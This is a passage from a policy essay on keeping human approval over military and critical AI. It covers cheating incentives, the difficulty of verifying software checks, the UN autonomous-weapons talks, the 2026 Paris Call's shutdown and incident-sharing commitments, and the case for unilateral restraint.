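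4*d* + 2(*n* − *d*) = 2*n* + 2*d*.

Two armies that keep their checks get 3*n* each, which is more if *n* is greater than 2*d*. Cheating that stays hidden for one year therefore doesn't pay in a rivalry of more than two years, but cheating that stays hidden for ten years pays unless the rivalry lasts more than twenty. (If both sides knew exactly when the rivalry would end, each would have a reason to cheat just before that, so the promise is more stable when neither knows.)

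### Who would notice a breach

| Means of holding a limit | Who could notice a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulators, courts and whistleblowers | Secrecy, especially in military projects |
| Procurement terms | The buyer, through tests and logs | The buyer may want the limit gone |
| Liability and insurance | Courts after an accident, or an insurer that inspects beforehand | A company can't pay for a catastrophe |
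| Supplier conditions | The supplier, if it runs the model itself | The customer can switch suppliers |
| Mutual declarations | Intelligence agencies, if they are lucky | The parties have agreed no way to check |
| Treaties | Inspectors, if the treaty provides any | Governments can refuse to join, or leave |

A limit in a statute is harder to weaken than one in an organisation's own policy. The Pentagon's board cannot waive statutes, but it might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is a department rule. This is a good reason for Congress to put the most important limits into the defence act.

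Procurement terms work best for a utility or a bank that wants to limit an AI's authority and needs its supplier to respect that limit. The buyer can insist on complete logs, a way to switch the AI off, and the right to test the system with planted errors before paying.

Liability makes a company take into account harm to other people, which the game left out. But a company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, even if it causes $30 billion of damage. If it bears only a thirtieth of an accident cost of 2, its share is less than 0.07, and it still has a strong reason to automate. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that has to pay more than the company is worth has a reason to inspect the company's safeguards. Neither measure does much to restrain armed forces, because people can rarely sue them for a mistaken strike.

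Rivals can make declarations quickly, and officials can cite them when a colleague proposes breaking them. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though a breach of that declaration could easily go unnoticed.

### Verifying a human check inside software

Arms control inspectors usually look for something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned type of missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

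A drone that waits for a person's approval may be physically identical to one that does not. The difference could be one setting, which the owner can change minutes after an inspector leaves. Letting the inspector read all the software would reveal military secrets, and would not prove that the drones in the field run the same version. Even if the drone does require approval, the inspector cannot tell from the code whether the officer who gives it has time to think.

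The closest precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is discouraging. It has no formal system of verification, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

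Inspectors would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence of a human check:

- Foreign observers at a military exercise could time how long each approval takes and see whether officers ever refuse. The host can put on a show, but a force that never trains with human approval will find that hard.
- The number of officers who can approve strikes, set against the number of strikes, gives an upper limit on the time for each check. A large staff would not prove that anyone checks properly.
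- To stop a country from rewriting its logs, inspectors could collect a digital fingerprint of them every day, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later they could ask to see a few entries. The country could still record false entries in the first place.
- Inspectors could look for a physical switch that a person must close before a weapon can fire. Hardware is easier to check than software, though they could examine only a sample of weapons, and only on the day.

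These methods would work better together, because a country would have to fake consistent evidence for all of them. They suit large ships and missile batteries better than thousands of cheap drones.

The arms control paper suggests monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, since inspectors could measure it. Monitoring might limit how capable military models become, but it would not show whether a person approves their decisions. More surprisingly, the paper also proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep human control. A country has reason to do so even if it doesn't trust its rival, because it also suffers when the rival's machine attacks by mistake.

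### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed that they negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner, and that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

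Because the members decide by consensus, that majority was not enough. On 21 November their conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The members instead told a group of experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

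Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. An agreed draft would be useful because governments could copy its definitions into their own laws. But the countries that blocked a treaty this year can block one again in 2028, and the convention has no inspectors.

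The 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to one could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s when talks under the convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries eventually joined the resulting treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia used mines in Ukraine. A treaty can therefore change what most countries do, but the members that feel most threatened by a country outside it may still leave.

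### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is a declaration about the most advanced AI models in general. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

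The companies promised ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. It also does not reserve for people any decision about weapons, power grids or payments.

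The part on incidents is the most useful for limiting AI authority. The signers recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Such information could correct a false belief that a system is safe. So far, the signers have agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The shared record would have large gaps without Google and Meta, whose models also entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

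### Whether to show restraint alone

Some defence officials and analysts think it is dangerous for one country to hold back alone. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the United States declined to support a UN resolution on autonomous weapons because it wanted to keep its technological lead over China and Russia, which the article describes as showing little regard for international norms. When the game leaves out losses from accidents, an army that keeps its checks while its rival automates gets 1, the worst result. CSIS points out that people are expensive and vulnerable on a battlefield, so restraint can also lead to soldiers' deaths. Some scholars argue that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power or revealing weaknesses to an enemy.

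The opposing view is that a human check mainly protects the army that keeps it. The check can stop the army from shooting down its own aircraft or starting a war its government doesn't want, and it makes the whole force harder for a hacker or plotter to seize. None of these benefits depends on the rival doing the same. When the United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly kept making them, but the Americans lost little because they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the people known to have died were Soviet citizens.

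It is easy to argue for restraint with biological weapons, because they are hard to aim and slow to act. The argument is much weaker for missile defence, where a navy could lose ships while waiting for a person's approval.

An army can also limit the harm from misjudging its rival. It could build and test an automated mode for a narrow task, such as defending a base against drones, and keep it switched off behind a physical key. If a rival automated first, its lead would then be shorter. But the rival may not believe the mode is off, and a frightened commander may turn the key in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm. The army should therefore decide in peacetime who may turn the key, what evidence they need, and when the mode switches itself off again.
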